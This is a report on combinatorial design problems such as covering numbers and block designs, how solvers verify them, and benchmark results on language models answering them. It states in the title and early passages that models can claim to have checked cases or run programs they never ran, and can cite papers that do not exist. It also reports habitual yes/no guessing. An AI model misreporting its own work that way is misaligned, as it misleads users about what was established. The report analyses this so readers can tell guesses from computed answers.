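# Why language models guess on combinatorial design problems and invent the literature to support the guess

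## What is a combinatorial design problem, and what does it take to compute the answer?

In a combinatorial design problem, the goal is to find a family of sets that meets exact conditions, or the smallest such family. As a small example, a user might tell a chatbot that nine people will meet in groups of five, and ask for the smallest number of groups that puts every two people together at least once.

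The answer is five. A standard formula gives four, which looks just as reasonable. A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, can produce either number and add that it checked all the cases and that a certain paper proves the result, even if it checked none and the paper doesn't exist. Researchers use the word *hallucination* for a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. *Fabrication* is a narrower word for a hallucination that invents a specific item, such as a program's output or a reference. Telling a guess from a calculation requires knowing roughly what the calculation involves, so the mathematics comes first.

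### Blocks, designs and coverings

Mathematicians call the people *points* and the groups *blocks*. A *combinatorial design* is a collection of blocks, all drawn from one finite set of points, that satisfies an exact condition.

In a *balanced incomplete block design* (BIBD), all blocks have the same size and every pair of points lies together in the same number of blocks. "Incomplete" means that no block contains every point. By convention, v is the number of points, k is the number of points in each block, and λ (lambda) is the number of blocks that contain any given pair. A famous small example has v = 7, k = 3 and λ = 1. Its blocks are 124, 235, 346, 457, 156, 267 and 137, where 124 means the block containing points 1, 2 and 4. Seven points make 21 pairs and each block contains three pairs, so seven blocks are exactly enough to cover every pair once. Statisticians use these designs to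 plan experiments in which each batch has room for only a few of the treatments.

A *Steiner system* applies the same requirement to subsets that may be larger than pairs. *Large Steiner Systems*, a problem page from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, defines the requirement as every subset of r points lying in exactly one block. The seven-point design is a Steiner system with r = 2.

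A *covering design* is a family of k-point blocks on v points in which every t points lie together in at least one block, rather than exactly one. The *covering number*, C(v,k,t), is the smallest possible number of blocks. For the nine people, the number needed is C(9,5,2). *Generalized covering designs and clique coverings* (2010) points out that a covering design always exists, because one can take every possible block, which here means 126 groups, and discard the unnecessary ones. The interesting question is how few blocks are enough. If a Steiner system exists, its number of blocks is the covering number, because it covers every t points exactly once and no smaller family could cover them all.

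### Existence, construction and minimality

People ask different questions about designs and easily confuse them. The *existence* question is whether any design with the given numbers exists. *Construction* means producing one, and the explicit object, usually a list of blocks, is called a *witness*. *Minimality* is the claim that no smaller family of blocks would work.

A witness also proves that a design exists. In *Using Code Generation to Solve Open Instances of Combinatorial Design Problems*, Rosin (2025) counts either the design itself or a proof that there is none as a solution to an existence problem. But a proof of existence need not include a witness, so someone can correctly answer that a design exists without being able to produce one. Peter Keevash proved in 2014 that Steiner systems exist for values of r above 5, and nobody has ever written one down. Epoch AI lists finding any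 example with fewer than 200 points and r between 6 and 9 as an unsolved problem.

Proving the minimum size of a covering requires constructing a covering of that size and showing that no smaller one exists. In *Minimum (12, 6, 3) Covers*, Gordon, Patashnik and colleagues (1994) proved that C(12,6,3) = 15 by constructing a covering with 15 blocks and showing that every covering has at least 15. They also found 68 coverings of that size, none of which can be turned into another by renaming the points. A correct covering may therefore look nothing like the published one, so comparing the two lists by eye is a poor test of correctness.

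### The nine people, worked in full

Each person has eight others to meet and meets four in each group, so everyone must attend at least two groups. Nine people attending two groups each fill 18 places. A group has five places, and 18/5 is 3.6, so there must be at least four groups.

This is the *Schönheim bound*, after J. Schönheim, who published it in 1964. With ⌈ ⌉ for rounding up to a whole number, it reads

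C(9,5,2) ≥ ⌈9/5 × ⌈8/4⌉⌉ = ⌈18/5⌉ = 4.

The general form is C(v,k,t) ≥ ⌈(v/k) × C(v−1,k−1,t−1)⌉, and the reasoning is the same. If we take all the blocks through one point and delete that point from them, the shortened blocks must still cover every set of t−1 of the other points. Each point therefore lies in at least C(v−1,k−1,t−1) blocks. Adding this up over all v points counts each block k times, so dividing by k gives the bound. Gordon, Kuperberg and Patashnik (1995), in *New constructions for covering designs*, call it the best general lower bound. Here it rules out three groups but does not prove that four are enough.

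Five blocks are enough to cover all 36 pairs. One solution is 12345, 16789, 26789, 34567 and 34589. The first block covers every pair among points 1 to 5. The second pairs point 1 with 6, 7, 8 and 9, the third does the same for point 2, and both cover the pairs among those four points. The fourth pairs 3, 4 and 5 with 6 and 7, and the fifth pairs them with 8 and 9.

The answer is therefore four or five, and deciding between them takes an argument beyond the formula. Suppose four groups are enough. Giving each of the nine people two places uses 18 of the 20 places and leaves two, so at most two people attend more than two groups and at least seven attend exactly two.

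Each of those seven people has to meet eight others in two groups, with four others in each. None of them can share both groups with anyone else, because they would then meet at most seven people. So no two of the seven attend the same pair of groups. But any two of them have to meet, so their pairs must have a group in common.

With the groups named A, B, C and D, a list of different pairs of letters can have at most three entries if every two pairs must share a letter. Once AB and AC are on the list, the only possible additions are AD and BC, and only one of them can be added because they have no letter in common. The seven people need seven different pairs, so four groups cannot work, and C(9,5,2) = 5.

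The same idea gives a general rule. *Links of minimum degree and exact covering numbers* (Gippini Requeijo, 2026) proves that when 2n > 3m, four blocks of m points can cover all pairs of n points if and only if 5m − 3n ≥ 0. For groups of five, 5m − 3n is −2 with nine people and 1 with eight, so four groups can cover all pairs of eight people but not of nine. *Coverings*, a handbook chapter by Gordon and Stinson, gives a minimum of five blocks for pair coverings whenever n/m is greater than 5/3 and at most 9/5. Nine people in groups of five are exactly at the upper limit.

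### When the arithmetic works and the design does not exist

A simple count was off by one in the nine-person problem, but for balanced designs it can work out perfectly even when no design exists. Suppose we have 15 points and blocks of five, and every pair of points must appear together in exactly two blocks. Each point must meet 14 others twice, which makes 28 meetings. Each block containing that point provides four of them, so the point must lie in seven blocks. The 15 points then fill 105 places in total, which at five per block makes 21 blocks, so both divisions give whole numbers.

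Another quick test is Fisher's inequality, which requires a BIBD to have at least as many blocks as points. *2014 PhD Summer School in Discrete Mathematics*, a volume of lecture notes, gives the example of 21 points in blocks of six with λ = 1. This design passes the divisibility conditions but would have only 14 blocks, so it cannot exist. The 15-point design passes this test too, since it would have 21 blocks.

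The (15, 21, 7, 5, 2) design meets the obvious arithmetic conditions but does not exist. Stanton and Buskens (1990), in *An Upper Approximation to the BIBD (15, 21, 7, 5, 2)*, describe it as the only BIBD with blocks of five that fails to exist. According to Mathon and Rosa (1989), in *On the (15,5, λ)-Family of BIBDs*, the conditions are enough in every other case with blocks of three, four or five.

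The reason lies in a larger design, which would have 22 points and 22 blocks of seven, with every pair of points in exactly two blocks. A design with as many blocks as points is *symmetric*, and any two blocks of a symmetric design share exactly λ points, here two. Deleting one block and its seven points would therefore leave 15 points and 21 blocks, each reduced from seven points to five. Every remaining pair would still lie in two blocks, since the deleted block contained none of the remaining points, so this would be the 15-point design. Mathon and Rosa rely on the converse, that any 15-point design with these numbers would have to come from a 22-point design in this way. A theorem of Bruck, Ryser and Chowla says that a symmetric design on an even number of points can exist only if k − λ is a perfect square. Here k − λ is 7 − 2 = 5, which is not a perfect square, so neither design exists.

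Stanton and Buskens constructed 22 blocks that cover every pair at least twice, with ten surplus repetitions, and 22 is the minimum. Anyone who only did the division would answer 21, which is wrong but looks plausible.

### Checking is quick, searching may not be

A short program, called a *checker*, can test a proposed witness. For the nine-person problem, it confirms that each block has five points, then searches up to five blocks for each of the 36 pairs, which takes at most 180 look-ups. For a 41-block covering of all sets of four among 12 points, the same program needs about 20,000. A computer does either in well under a second, and the result does not depend on where the witness came from.

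Finding the witness can require a very large search. There are 126 possible groups of five among nine people, about 10 million ways to choose four of those groups, and 244 million ways to choose five. A computer could check those one by one. But 12 points have 924 possible blocks of six, and there are roughly 10^70 ways to choose 40 of them, so any practical search has to skip nearly all of the combinations.

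One way to skip it is to follow a rule of thumb. The greedy method of Gordon and colleagues always takes the block that covers the most sets still uncovered, and breaks ties by taking the earliest in the list. Applied to the nine people with the groups in dictionary order, it picks 12345, 16789, 23467, 23489 and 56789, which cover 10, 10, 6, 6 and 4 new pairs. These five groups cover all 36 pairs and are the same arrangement as the witness above, with points 2 and 5 exchanged. Gordon and colleagues say, however, that greedy coverings are not optimal in general. Other methods begin with random blocks and improve them by small changes. All these methods can find a witness, but none can show that a smaller one is impossible, because a failed search may have missed one that exists.

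To prove impossibility, mathematicians often use a *solver*, a program that searches systematically for a witness or proves that none exists. They first translate the problem into yes-or-no variables and conditions on them. For the nine people, each of the 126 groups has a variable meaning "this group is in the family". Each of the 36 pairs has a condition that at least one of the 35 groups containing that pair is in the family, and a last condition limits the family to four groups. The conditions are *satisfiable* if some choice of yes and no meets them all, in which case that choice is a witness, and *unsatisfiable* otherwise. Here they are unsatisfiable with a limit of four and satisfiable with a limit of five.

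A proof that no smaller design exists can come decades after the witness. Gordon and colleagues listed a 41-block covering for C(12,6,4) in their 1995 tables and credited it to a random search method. Whether 40 blocks would be enough remained open until Krug (2026) ruled it out in *The covering number C(12, 6, 4) is 41*. Forty blocks of six have 240 places, and each of the 12 points needs at least 20, so every point would have to lie in exactly 20 blocks. Krug ruled out this possibility with a case analysis in 81 formulas. A solver found each one unsatisfiable, and separate programs checked the proofs. Dennison Bertram had announced a different computer-assisted proof of the same value only days earlier.

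Gippini Requeijo settles 25 more covering numbers, each by showing that no covering can have one block fewer than the known one. For example, the Schönheim bound for C(18,11,3) gives 9, and the answer is 10. The proofs use 2,370 formulas. Two separately written programs each produced a version of every formula, and a formally verified checker accepted every refutation. The paper has a section on what a reader must still trust, such as the claim that the formulas express the mathematical question correctly. In seven further cases, the author stopped the solver after it had written more than 3.5 gigabytes of proof without finishing.

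### Bounds and tables of best known values

When nobody knows the exact value, people may still know an interval that contains it. A witness gives an *upper bound*, since the minimum cannot exceed the size of a known covering. A proof that all families below a certain size fail gives a *lower bound*. Before July 2026, C(12,6,4) was recorded as at least 40 and at most 41. The lower bound of 40 used the known value of a smaller covering number, while the plain Schönheim formula, iterated all the way down, gives only 36. Sound calculations therefore produce 36, 40 and 41 as bounds, but only one of these is the covering number.

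Mathematicians collect such bounds in tables. The standard one for coverings has been the La Jolla Combinatorics Repository, which Daniel Gordon started in 1996 and to which hundreds of researchers have contributed. Its page *Covering Designs* describes a collection of coverings with up to 100 points, blocks of up to 25 points and t up to 8. The number of blocks in each covering is an upper bound on the corresponding C(v,k,t). Each entry is the best covering anyone has submitted, but it may not be the smallest possible.

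*Generalized covering designs and clique coverings* reports that the exact values for pair coverings are all known when v is at most 13/4 times k. Many other values are unknown, and Gippini Requeijo counts 443 entries in the La Jolla table where the upper and lower bounds differ by exactly one. Gordon and Stinson remark that most lower bounds beyond Schönheim's concern individual cases and typically require "analysis of many cases or extensive computer searches".

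Anyone who wants the "best known value" also needs to know which table it came from and when. The La Jolla databases took no changes after 1 March 2026, and newer improvements go to a successor, the Covering Repository. On 20 October 2026, the repository still listed all 25 of Gippini Requeijo's cases with a gap of one.

### What a language model does with the question

A language model continues text one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. "Four" and "five" are both likely continuations of "the minimum number of groups is". The model can produce either one even if no list of groups or argument about overlapping pairs appears anywhere.

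A model can also write more before it commits to an answer. This working text is its *chain of thought*, which chatbots often hide from the user. A *reasoning model* is trained with rewards for using that text well. Rosin (2025), in *Using Reasoning Models to Generate Search Heuristics that Solve Open Instances*, describes the training as reinforcement learning of a process that develops and refines the answer in writing. The nine-person proof would fit in a chain of thought, but a search through millions of families would not.

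A language model can use *tool calls* to run programs or search the web. It writes a request in an agreed format, and software outside the model carries out the request and returns the result as text for the model to continue from. A tool call can run a checker on a proposed list of blocks or pass a set of conditions to a solver, and programs that models wrote have found designs that were new to the literature. But a model can also write that it ran a program when it didn't.

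In this report, a *guess* is an answer produced without steps that would establish it, even if it is right. For example, C(9,5,2) is five, but a model that answers "five" without such steps is guessing. It is also guessing if it dimly recalls the number from a table in its training data. If it looks up the number in the actual table through a tool call, the answer rests on somebody else's proof and is not a guess. A computed answer comes with the steps that establish it. An upper bound needs a witness that passes the checker, a minimum needs a proof as well, and a claim that no such design exists needs only a proof.

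A language model may still contribute a good deal to a computed answer. Gippini Requeijo used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write the programs, draft the text and help find some of the arguments. Readers don't have to trust the models to accept the 25 numbers, because other programs can check the coverings, the formulas and the proofs of impossibility.

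## How well do models do on design problems when they cannot run a program?

The best models solve many design problems without running a program. Weaker models give an answer to nearly every problem, but most of their answers are wrong. The most detailed evidence comes from *MathConstraint* (Pati, Li and colleagues, 2026), a *benchmark*, which is a fixed set of test problems with a fixed method of scoring. It tested twelve language models on 329 hard problems and 266 easier ones about combinatorial objects. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, new at the time, solved 66.9% of the hard set, while Llama-3.3-70B, an older model from Meta, solved 8.5%.

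### How the test works

The hard set contains 39 types of problem. In one, the model has to construct a block design of the kind described above. In another, it has to construct a Latin square, a grid in which each symbol appears once in every row and every column. The set also includes constructing a Hadamard matrix, a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. In "social golfers" problems, the model has to schedule groups so that no two golfers play together more than once. Many of the other types concern networks. In a Ramsey problem, for example, the model has to colour every link between a number of points so that no group of points of a certain size has all its links in one colour.

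A program chose the numbers for each problem, wrote the question in English and passed the conditions to a solver. The solver either found a witness or proved that none existed, and Pati and colleagues dropped any problem that it couldn't settle within an hour. The solver settled half of the hard problems in about two and a half seconds or less.

In the test without tools, a model could write a chain of thought but could not run code. It had to finish with a short structured answer that stated whether a solution exists, gave one if so, and briefly explained the reasoning. The only options for existence were "true" and "false", so a model could not select "I don't know".

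A solver then checked each proposed solution against the original conditions, and any valid solution counted, even if it differed from the one on file. An answer of "impossible" counted as correct if the solver had proved impossibility, even if the model gave no proof. The scoring ignored explanations, so these results are evidence about guessed answers but don't show how often a model claims to have run a calculation that it never ran.

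### The scores, and what the failures consist of

The six models that Pati and colleagues class as leading solved between 72.6% and 87.6% of the problems on the easier set, and between 18.5% and 66.9% on the hard set. The table divides each model's 329 attempts on the hard set by outcome. "Wrong about existence" means the model answered "impossible" when a solution exists, or the reverse. "No usable answer" mostly means the model reached its output limit or gave an answer the scoring program couldn't read.

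| Model | Solved | Invalid solution | Wrong about existence | No usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 220 (66.9%) | 40 | 10 | 59 |
| Grok-4.20 | 191 (58.1%) | 32 | 101 | 5 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 170 (51.7%) | 51 | 18 | 90 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 156 (47.4%) | 82 | 36 | 55 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 140 (42.6%) | 47 | 12 | 130 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 130 (39.5%) | 32 | 20 | 147 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 130 (39.5%) | 27 | 172 | 0 |
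| Kimi-K2.6 | 118 (35.9%) | 23 | 14 | 174 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 112 (34.0%) | 90 | 49 | 78 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 82 (24.9%) | 169 | 73 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61 (18.5%) | 175 | 75 | 18 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 28 (8.5%) | 179 | 78 | 44 |

The scores don't distinguish wrong answers from missing ones, and models differ widely in how often they give each. Kimi-K2.6 solved barely a third of the problems, but in more than half of its attempts it gave no usable answer, nearly always because it ran out of room. When it did answer, it was right 76% of the time, compared with 70% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 81% for GPT-5.5. The problems these models left unfinished were probably harder, so these figures would fall if the models had to answer everything. Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, gave a usable answer to 311 of the 329 problems, but 250 of those answers were wrong.

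Checking a proposed design takes far less work than finding one. When a model submits a list of blocks that leaves out a pair, it either did not check the list or made a mistake in checking.

### The gap between "a solution exists" and a solution

Pati and colleagues define the *witness gap* as the share of problems on which a model correctly says whether a design exists, minus the share it solves. Llama-3.3-70B was right about existence on 207 problems (62.9%) and solved 28 (8.5%), a gap of 54.4 percentage points. The gap is 53.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 51.4 for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, but only 12.2 for GPT-5.5.

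Pati and colleagues read the models' working and attributed the gap to two patterns. Some models say that a solution exists but give an invalid one. Others fail to find a solution and conclude that none exists, which does not follow. Under the paper's formula, however, only invalid solutions widen the gap. Wrongly saying that no solution exists counts against a model on both measures, so it leaves the gap unchanged. Llama's 179 invalid solutions account for its entire gap.

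Pati and colleagues conclude that deciding existence is easier than constructing an object. This is surely true in general, but their figures support it less than they appear to. A solution exists for 228 of the 329 hard problems, so a model that always answered "a solution exists" would be right 69.3% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 72.0% of the time. Judging by its results, it seems to have given that answer for nearly every problem, including about 220 of the 228 solvable ones and at least 66 of the 101 impossible ones. Of the solutions it constructed, 44 were valid.

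### "Impossible" is the easy answer to get right

A model that always answered "unsatisfiable" would score 30.7% on the hard set, because 101 of the problems have no solution and the scoring requires no proof. Three of the twelve models scored below that. Pati and colleagues point out that Sonnet and Llama were not using this shortcut, since they gave that answer on only 16.8% and 24.8% of the problems with no solution.

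GPT-OSS-120B, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, shows the opposite habit. Its results imply that it answered "impossible" to 263 of the 329 problems. That answer was right for 96 of the 101 impossible problems and wrong for 167 of the 228 that have a solution. It wrote only about 500 tokens per problem on average, which is very little for ruling out every possible arrangement. On one type of network problem, GPT-OSS-120B scored 95% while GPT-5.5 scored 55%, but 21 of the 22 instances had no solution, so the higher score probably reflects its habit of answering "impossible" rather than better reasoning about networks.

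The habit of answering "impossible" also affects the ranking near the top. Grok-4.20, from xAI, came second with 58.1%. It got 93% of the impossible problems right, but it also answered "impossible" at least 94 times when a solution existed. It solved 43% of the 228 problems that required a solution, while GPT-5.5 solved 62% and Gemini-3.1-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 both did slightly better than Grok. The score on these problems is a better measure of whether a model can work out a design, because a model can almost never find a valid solution by luck. On the impossible problems, a model that answers "impossible" out of habit gets the same score as one that proves it.

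### Finding some solutions and claiming to have found all

A claim that a list is complete resembles a claim of impossibility, since both are about every case that the answer leaves out. In Computational Complexity's *ChatGPT gets an easy math problem wrong (I got it right)* (2026), a blog post from February, the computer scientist William Gasarch described a small example. The letters A to E stand for digits, A is not zero, and two letters may stand for the same digit. The problem is to find every solution of

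ABCDE + BCDE + CDE + DE + E = 20320.

Gasarch found seven solutions by hand. He then asked the free version of ChatGPT for all solutions to check whether he had missed any, but its list was incomplete.

The full enumeration is short. Counting how often each digit appears in each column turns the sum into 10000A + 2000B + 300C + 40D + 5E = 20320, so A must be 1 or 2. If A is 2, the other terms must total 320, so B is 0 and the solutions are 20080, 20078 and 20104. If A is 1, the other terms must total 10,320. With B = 5, the last three terms must again total 320, which gives 15080, 15078 and 15104. With B = 4, they must total 2,320, and the only solution is 14754. If B is any smaller, the last three terms cannot reach the remainder.

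Anyone can check one of these seven numbers with a single addition. Knowing that there is no eighth requires going through all the cases. Skipping B = 4, for example, would leave six correct solutions and no visible error. Gasarch wrote that ChatGPT took the right approach but missed a few cases, and that a student would have earned a lot of partial credit for the same work. He also said that it did not hallucinate on this problem, although it had on others.

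One conversation is weak evidence, and the model was already old when the post appeared. Gasarch suspected it was GPT-5.1. A reader replied that GPT-5.2 Thinking, a reasoning model, got the problem right. Lance Fortnow, who writes the blog with Gasarch, found all seven with a paid version that wrote a program. He reported that ChatGPT also did fine when he asked for a logical solution. An unsigned reply to Fortnow suggested that somebody might have posted the method online by then.

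### Block designs and their relatives

Nine problems in Pati and colleagues' hard set ask for a balanced incomplete block design, and a design exists for all nine. GPT-5.5 answered that a design exists for all nine and produced a valid one for five. DeepSeek-V4-Pro produced three valid designs, Qwen3.6-Plus two, and Gemini-3.1-Pro and Kimi-K2.6 one each. The other seven models produced no valid designs, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered that a design exists for eight of the nine problems and Claude Opus 4.7 for seven.

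All nine of these designs exist, so the problems do not test whether a model would notice a case like the 15-point design discussed earlier, which does not exist even though all the divisions work out. A model that answered "yes" whenever the arithmetic works would have made no mistakes about existence here. Much of the hard set has the same weakness, because every instance has a solution in 24 of the 39 problem types and no instance has one in another seven.

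The golfers' schedules, which resemble block designs, gave similar results. All 16 problems have a solution. GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.6-Plus each produced valid schedules for eight of them and Grok-4.20 for seven. Sonnet and Llama produced none, although both answered every time that a schedule exists. Hadamard matrices were easier. Seven models built three of the four, perhaps because mathematicians have simple recipes for many sizes. The most familiar recipe doubles the size of a matrix by placing four copies of it in a square and reversing the signs in one copy. A model that knows the recipe only has to follow it, but it may have to search for a solution when the conditions are unfamiliar.

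Other results suggest that familiarity matters. Some of the easier problems included part of a solution for the model to complete. This should shorten the search, but it usually rules out well-known solutions. All twelve models did worse on these problems than on the other solvable problems in the easier set. GPT-5.5 solved 76% of them and 95% of the others, and GPT-OSS-120B solved 53% and 74%. The two groups may contain different mixes of problem types, which could explain part of the difference.

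The solver's running time was also a poor guide to which hard problems the models would fail. Its correlation with their accuracy was only −0.15, where −1 would mean that accuracy fell steadily as the solver's time rose, and 0 would mean no such relationship. Problems are apparently difficult for language models mainly for reasons other than those that slow a systematic search.

### How far to trust the percentages

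Pati and colleagues wanted the benchmark to still separate strong models from weak ones, so they included a problem in the hard set only if at least one of the six leading models had failed it. The hard set is therefore harder than a random sample of the problems the program generated, and GPT-5.5's score of 66.9% understates how often it would succeed on such a sample.

Each model also had only one attempt at each problem. Pati and colleagues put the resulting statistical error at no more than 2.8 percentage points for the whole set. The error is much larger for nine block designs, because each design changes the score by 11 points.

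The models also ran under unequal conditions. Most of the reasoning models ran at their highest setting, while Claude Opus 4.7 had a budget of 8,000 tokens for extended thinking and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had none. Sonnet's 18.5% is good evidence of how a capable model performs after relatively little working, but not of the best it can do. With a Python interpreter, the same model solved 70.5%. The nominal output limit was 16,384 tokens, but Qwen3.6-Plus averaged nearly 52,000 according to the usage logs, so some models evidently had more room than others. Gemini-3.1-Pro lost 56 attempts because the scoring program could not read its answers, some of which may have contained valid solutions.

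### Models released since then

By September 2026, *The Endless Exam* (Zhang, 2026) had tested stronger models on 69 construction problems from fourteen families, including covering designs and sets of Latin squares. In the main comparison, each model made one attempt per problem, with up to 128,000 tokens and no tools. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra produced a valid object for all 69 problems at high effort. Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 57 at high effort and 61 at medium, and GPT-5.6 Luna for 47 at high effort.

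These numbers are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because valid objects are often easy to make in Zhang's test. Any covering counts as valid, even one with far too many blocks. The score is the number of blocks in a reference covering divided by the number in the model's covering, so a score of 1 matches the reference. Thirty of the 69 problems use the best published result as the reference. Astra, working without tools, averaged 0.76 on those 30, and no model beat a published record.

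In a separate experiment, Zhang tested models on coverings of increasing size, with two attempts per model at each size. Each covering had to include every set of three points in at least one block of six. The table gives the number of blocks in the best published covering, Zhang's simple baseline (the better of a standard construction and a ten-second search), and Astra's answers. The Astra figures are estimates based on its average scores.

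| Points | Best published | Zhang's baseline | GPT-6 Astra, no tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 15 | 16 | 15 |
| 16 | 38 | 48 | about 44 |
| 24 | 116 | 181 | about 123 |
| 30 | 225 | 366 | about 268 |

All eight of Astra's coverings were valid. The largest ones cover all 4,060 triples of 30 points, and at every size Astra did better than the baseline program. Picking a plausible number would not give a model a list of 268 blocks that misses no triple. Weaker models failed more often. GPT-5.6 Luna produced valid coverings in both attempts for 12 and 16 points, in one attempt for 24 points and in neither for 30. Qwen3.8-27B at high effort and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at low effort both failed twice on 12 points.

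Zhang describes in detail how Astra solved another of the problems. The goal is to find as many points as possible, each with twelve coordinates equal to 0, 1 or 2, such that no three different points add up to a multiple of 3 in every coordinate. There are 531,441 points to choose from. Astra started with a set of 112 points that solves the six-coordinate version of the problem and is known to be the largest possible. It then joined each point in that set to every point in the set, including itself, which gives 112 × 112 = 12,544 points with twelve coordinates.

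This works because three points of the smaller set can add up to zero only if they are all the same point. If three of the joined points added up to zero, their first halves would also add up to zero, and so would their second halves, so the three joined points would have to be identical. A checker can therefore confirm the answer by examining only the 112 points, without searching the larger space. The best published set has 12,928 points, about 3% more than the joined set.

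More reasoning effort does not always help. Claude Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, gave valid answers to 86% of Zhang's problems at medium effort but only 52% at high effort. At high effort, it used all 128,000 tokens on 32 of the 69 problems.

Astra may have recalled the covering of 12 points from its training data, since the best coverings of that size have been in print since the 1990s. The list establishes the upper bound either way, because it passes the checker. Zhang's test doesn't require a proof that 15 blocks is the minimum. That proof comes from the 1994 paper by Gordon, Patashnik and colleagues.

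## How can a guess be told from a worked-out answer?

A program can check a list of blocks wherever the list came from, but a one-word answer leaves nothing to check. When a model correctly says that four groups of five are not enough for nine people, the answer looks the same whether the model went through the argument about overlapping pairs, recalled the number from a table, or answered "no" out of habit.

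A model that answers by habit can be right quite often when a question has only two possible answers. Suppose it answers that four groups are enough whenever the Schönheim formula gives four. The formula gives four for both eight and nine people, but four groups are enough only in the case of eight. Anyone who asked only about eight people would see a correct answer and would need to ask about nine as well to expose the habit, because the model would wrongly give the same answer there.

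Researchers have built a more general version of this test out of the kind of problem that solvers handle.

### Satisfiability

In *Boolean satisfiability*, or SAT, each variable can be true or false. Each condition, called a *clause*, is a list of variables joined by "or", and any of them may have a "not" in front. The question is whether some choice of values makes every clause true. For example, take these three clauses:

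- a or b
- not a
- not b

The second clause makes a false and the third makes b false, so the first clause fails and the formula is unsatisfiable. Removing the single word "not" from the third clause, "not b", would make the formula satisfiable, with a false and b true.

Design problems fit this form because each possible block is either in the family or not, as in the nine-person problem. The seven-point design needs 35 variables, one for each possible block of three. Points 1 and 2 must appear together in exactly one block. One clause, "123 or 124 or 125 or 126 or 127", requires at least one such block, and ten clauses such as "not 123 or not 124" rule out more than one. Doing the same for all 21 pairs gives 231 clauses. Any choice of values that satisfies them all is a design.

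In the nine-person problem, the limit of four groups needs clauses too. The simplest way is to write one clause for each set of five possible groups, requiring that at least one of them be left out. That takes 244 million clauses, but adding variables that keep a running count reduces that to about a thousand.

Most tests of language models use *3-SAT*, in which every clause has three entries. This loses nothing in principle, because extra variables can split a long clause into clauses of three. A clause of three fails only when all three entries are false, so it rules out one in eight possible assignments of values. Random formulas therefore go from almost always satisfiable to almost never satisfiable as the number of clauses per variable rises past about 4.26. Solving is hardest near that point, because formulas well below it have many solutions and formulas well above it lead to contradictions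 after only a few choices.

Random formulas also have an advantage over famous designs as test questions. Nobody has published the answer to a newly generated formula, so a model can't be recalling it.

### The habit of answering "satisfiable"

Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, tested 12 models on random 3-SAT formulas with 75 variables. They generated 320 formulas at each of five ratios, from 3.5 to 5.5 clauses per variable, and found the right answers with the solver MiniSat.

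Most of the models called nearly every formula satisfiable. Most scored close to 100% at a ratio of 3.5, where nearly all the formulas are satisfiable, and close to zero at 5.0 and above, where few are. The scores fell because the models kept giving the same answer, not because they lost an ability.

OpenAI's GPT-5, o1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and a reasoning model from DeepSeek did not show this strong bias. But a model without the bias can still be guessing. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest of the four, was often wrong in both directions, and o1 leaned towards "unsatisfiable". Only GPT-5's share of "satisfiable" answers fell steadily as the number of clauses rose, and it fell later and more gradually than the correct share did.

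The bias towards "satisfiable" is common but not universal, since GPT-OSS-120B answered "impossible" to most of the problems in the previous section. Because models can be biased either way, a score on only one kind of formula is hard to interpret. *SATBench* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2025) turned formulas into 2,100 logic puzzles told as stories. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, got 65.0% of the hard unsatisfiable puzzles right, whereas tossing a coin would get 50% and always answering "unsatisfiable" would get 100%.

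Zhang and colleagues ran into the same difficulty in a second experiment. They collected unsatisfiable formulas with only 3.5 to 4.0 clauses per variable, a range in which a model that went by the number of clauses would answer "satisfiable". They used 70 formulas at each size, from 5 to 140 variables. Accuracy dropped sharply from 25 variables upwards, though the reasoning models held up better than the others. The test exposes a habit of answering "satisfiable", but because every formula was unsatisfiable, a model that always answered "unsatisfiable" would get full marks.

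### Formulas in pairs

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose pairing each unsatisfiable formula with an almost identical satisfiable one. A program flips one entry, for example from x to "not x", and uses the solver to check whether the formula now has a solution. If flipping an entry doesn't work, the program tries replacing one variable with another, and then deleting a clause. The model receives each formula separately and earns credit only if it gets both right.

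In the smallest 3-SAT example, three variables have eight possible assignments, and each three-variable clause rules out exactly one of them. Eight different clauses therefore rule out every assignment, so the formula has no solution. Negating one variable in one clause turns that clause into a copy of another, which leaves one assignment that satisfies the formula. The two formulas have the same length and the same variables, so telling them apart reliably requires checking which variables are negated in each clause.

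Zhang and colleagues call their score the *Accurate Differentiation Rate* (ADR). For M pairs, each with a satisfiable formula Sᵢ and an unsatisfiable one Uᵢ, it is

ADR = (1/M) × Σ [Sᵢ called satisfiable and Uᵢ called unsatisfiable],

where the bracket counts as 1 if both answers are right and 0 otherwise. The table shows what some simple ways of answering would score.

| Way of answering | Accuracy | ADR |
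|---|---|---|
| Always "satisfiable" | 50% | 0 |
| Tossing a coin | 50% | 0.25 |
| Right on all satisfiable formulas and 60% of the others | 80% | 0.60 |
| Right on everything | 100% | 1 |

If a model guesses "satisfiable" with probability p regardless of the formula, it gets both formulas in a pair right, one satisfiable and one unsatisfiable, with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25.

With 5 or 10 variables, ADR was close to 1. From 25 variables upwards, most of the models not trained for reasoning scored below 0.2. That is worse than random guessing, because a model that nearly always gives the same answer rarely gets both members of a pair right. At those sizes, every model except GPT-5 had an accuracy of around 50%.

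GPT-5 scored 0.79 with 25 variables. Neither habit nor memory of published answers could produce that score, so it is good evidence that GPT-5's answers depended on the details of the formulas. The score doesn't show how GPT-5 used those details, or that any particular answer came with steps that would prove it.

With 50 variables, GPT-5 scored 0.35, but only about 20% of the runs finished before the time limit. The score must cover only finished runs, because counting unfinished runs as failures would have kept it at or below 0.2. If the test used the usual 70 pairs, at most about 14 were complete, and 0.35 of those is about five, which is too few to distinguish GPT-5 from random guessing at this size.

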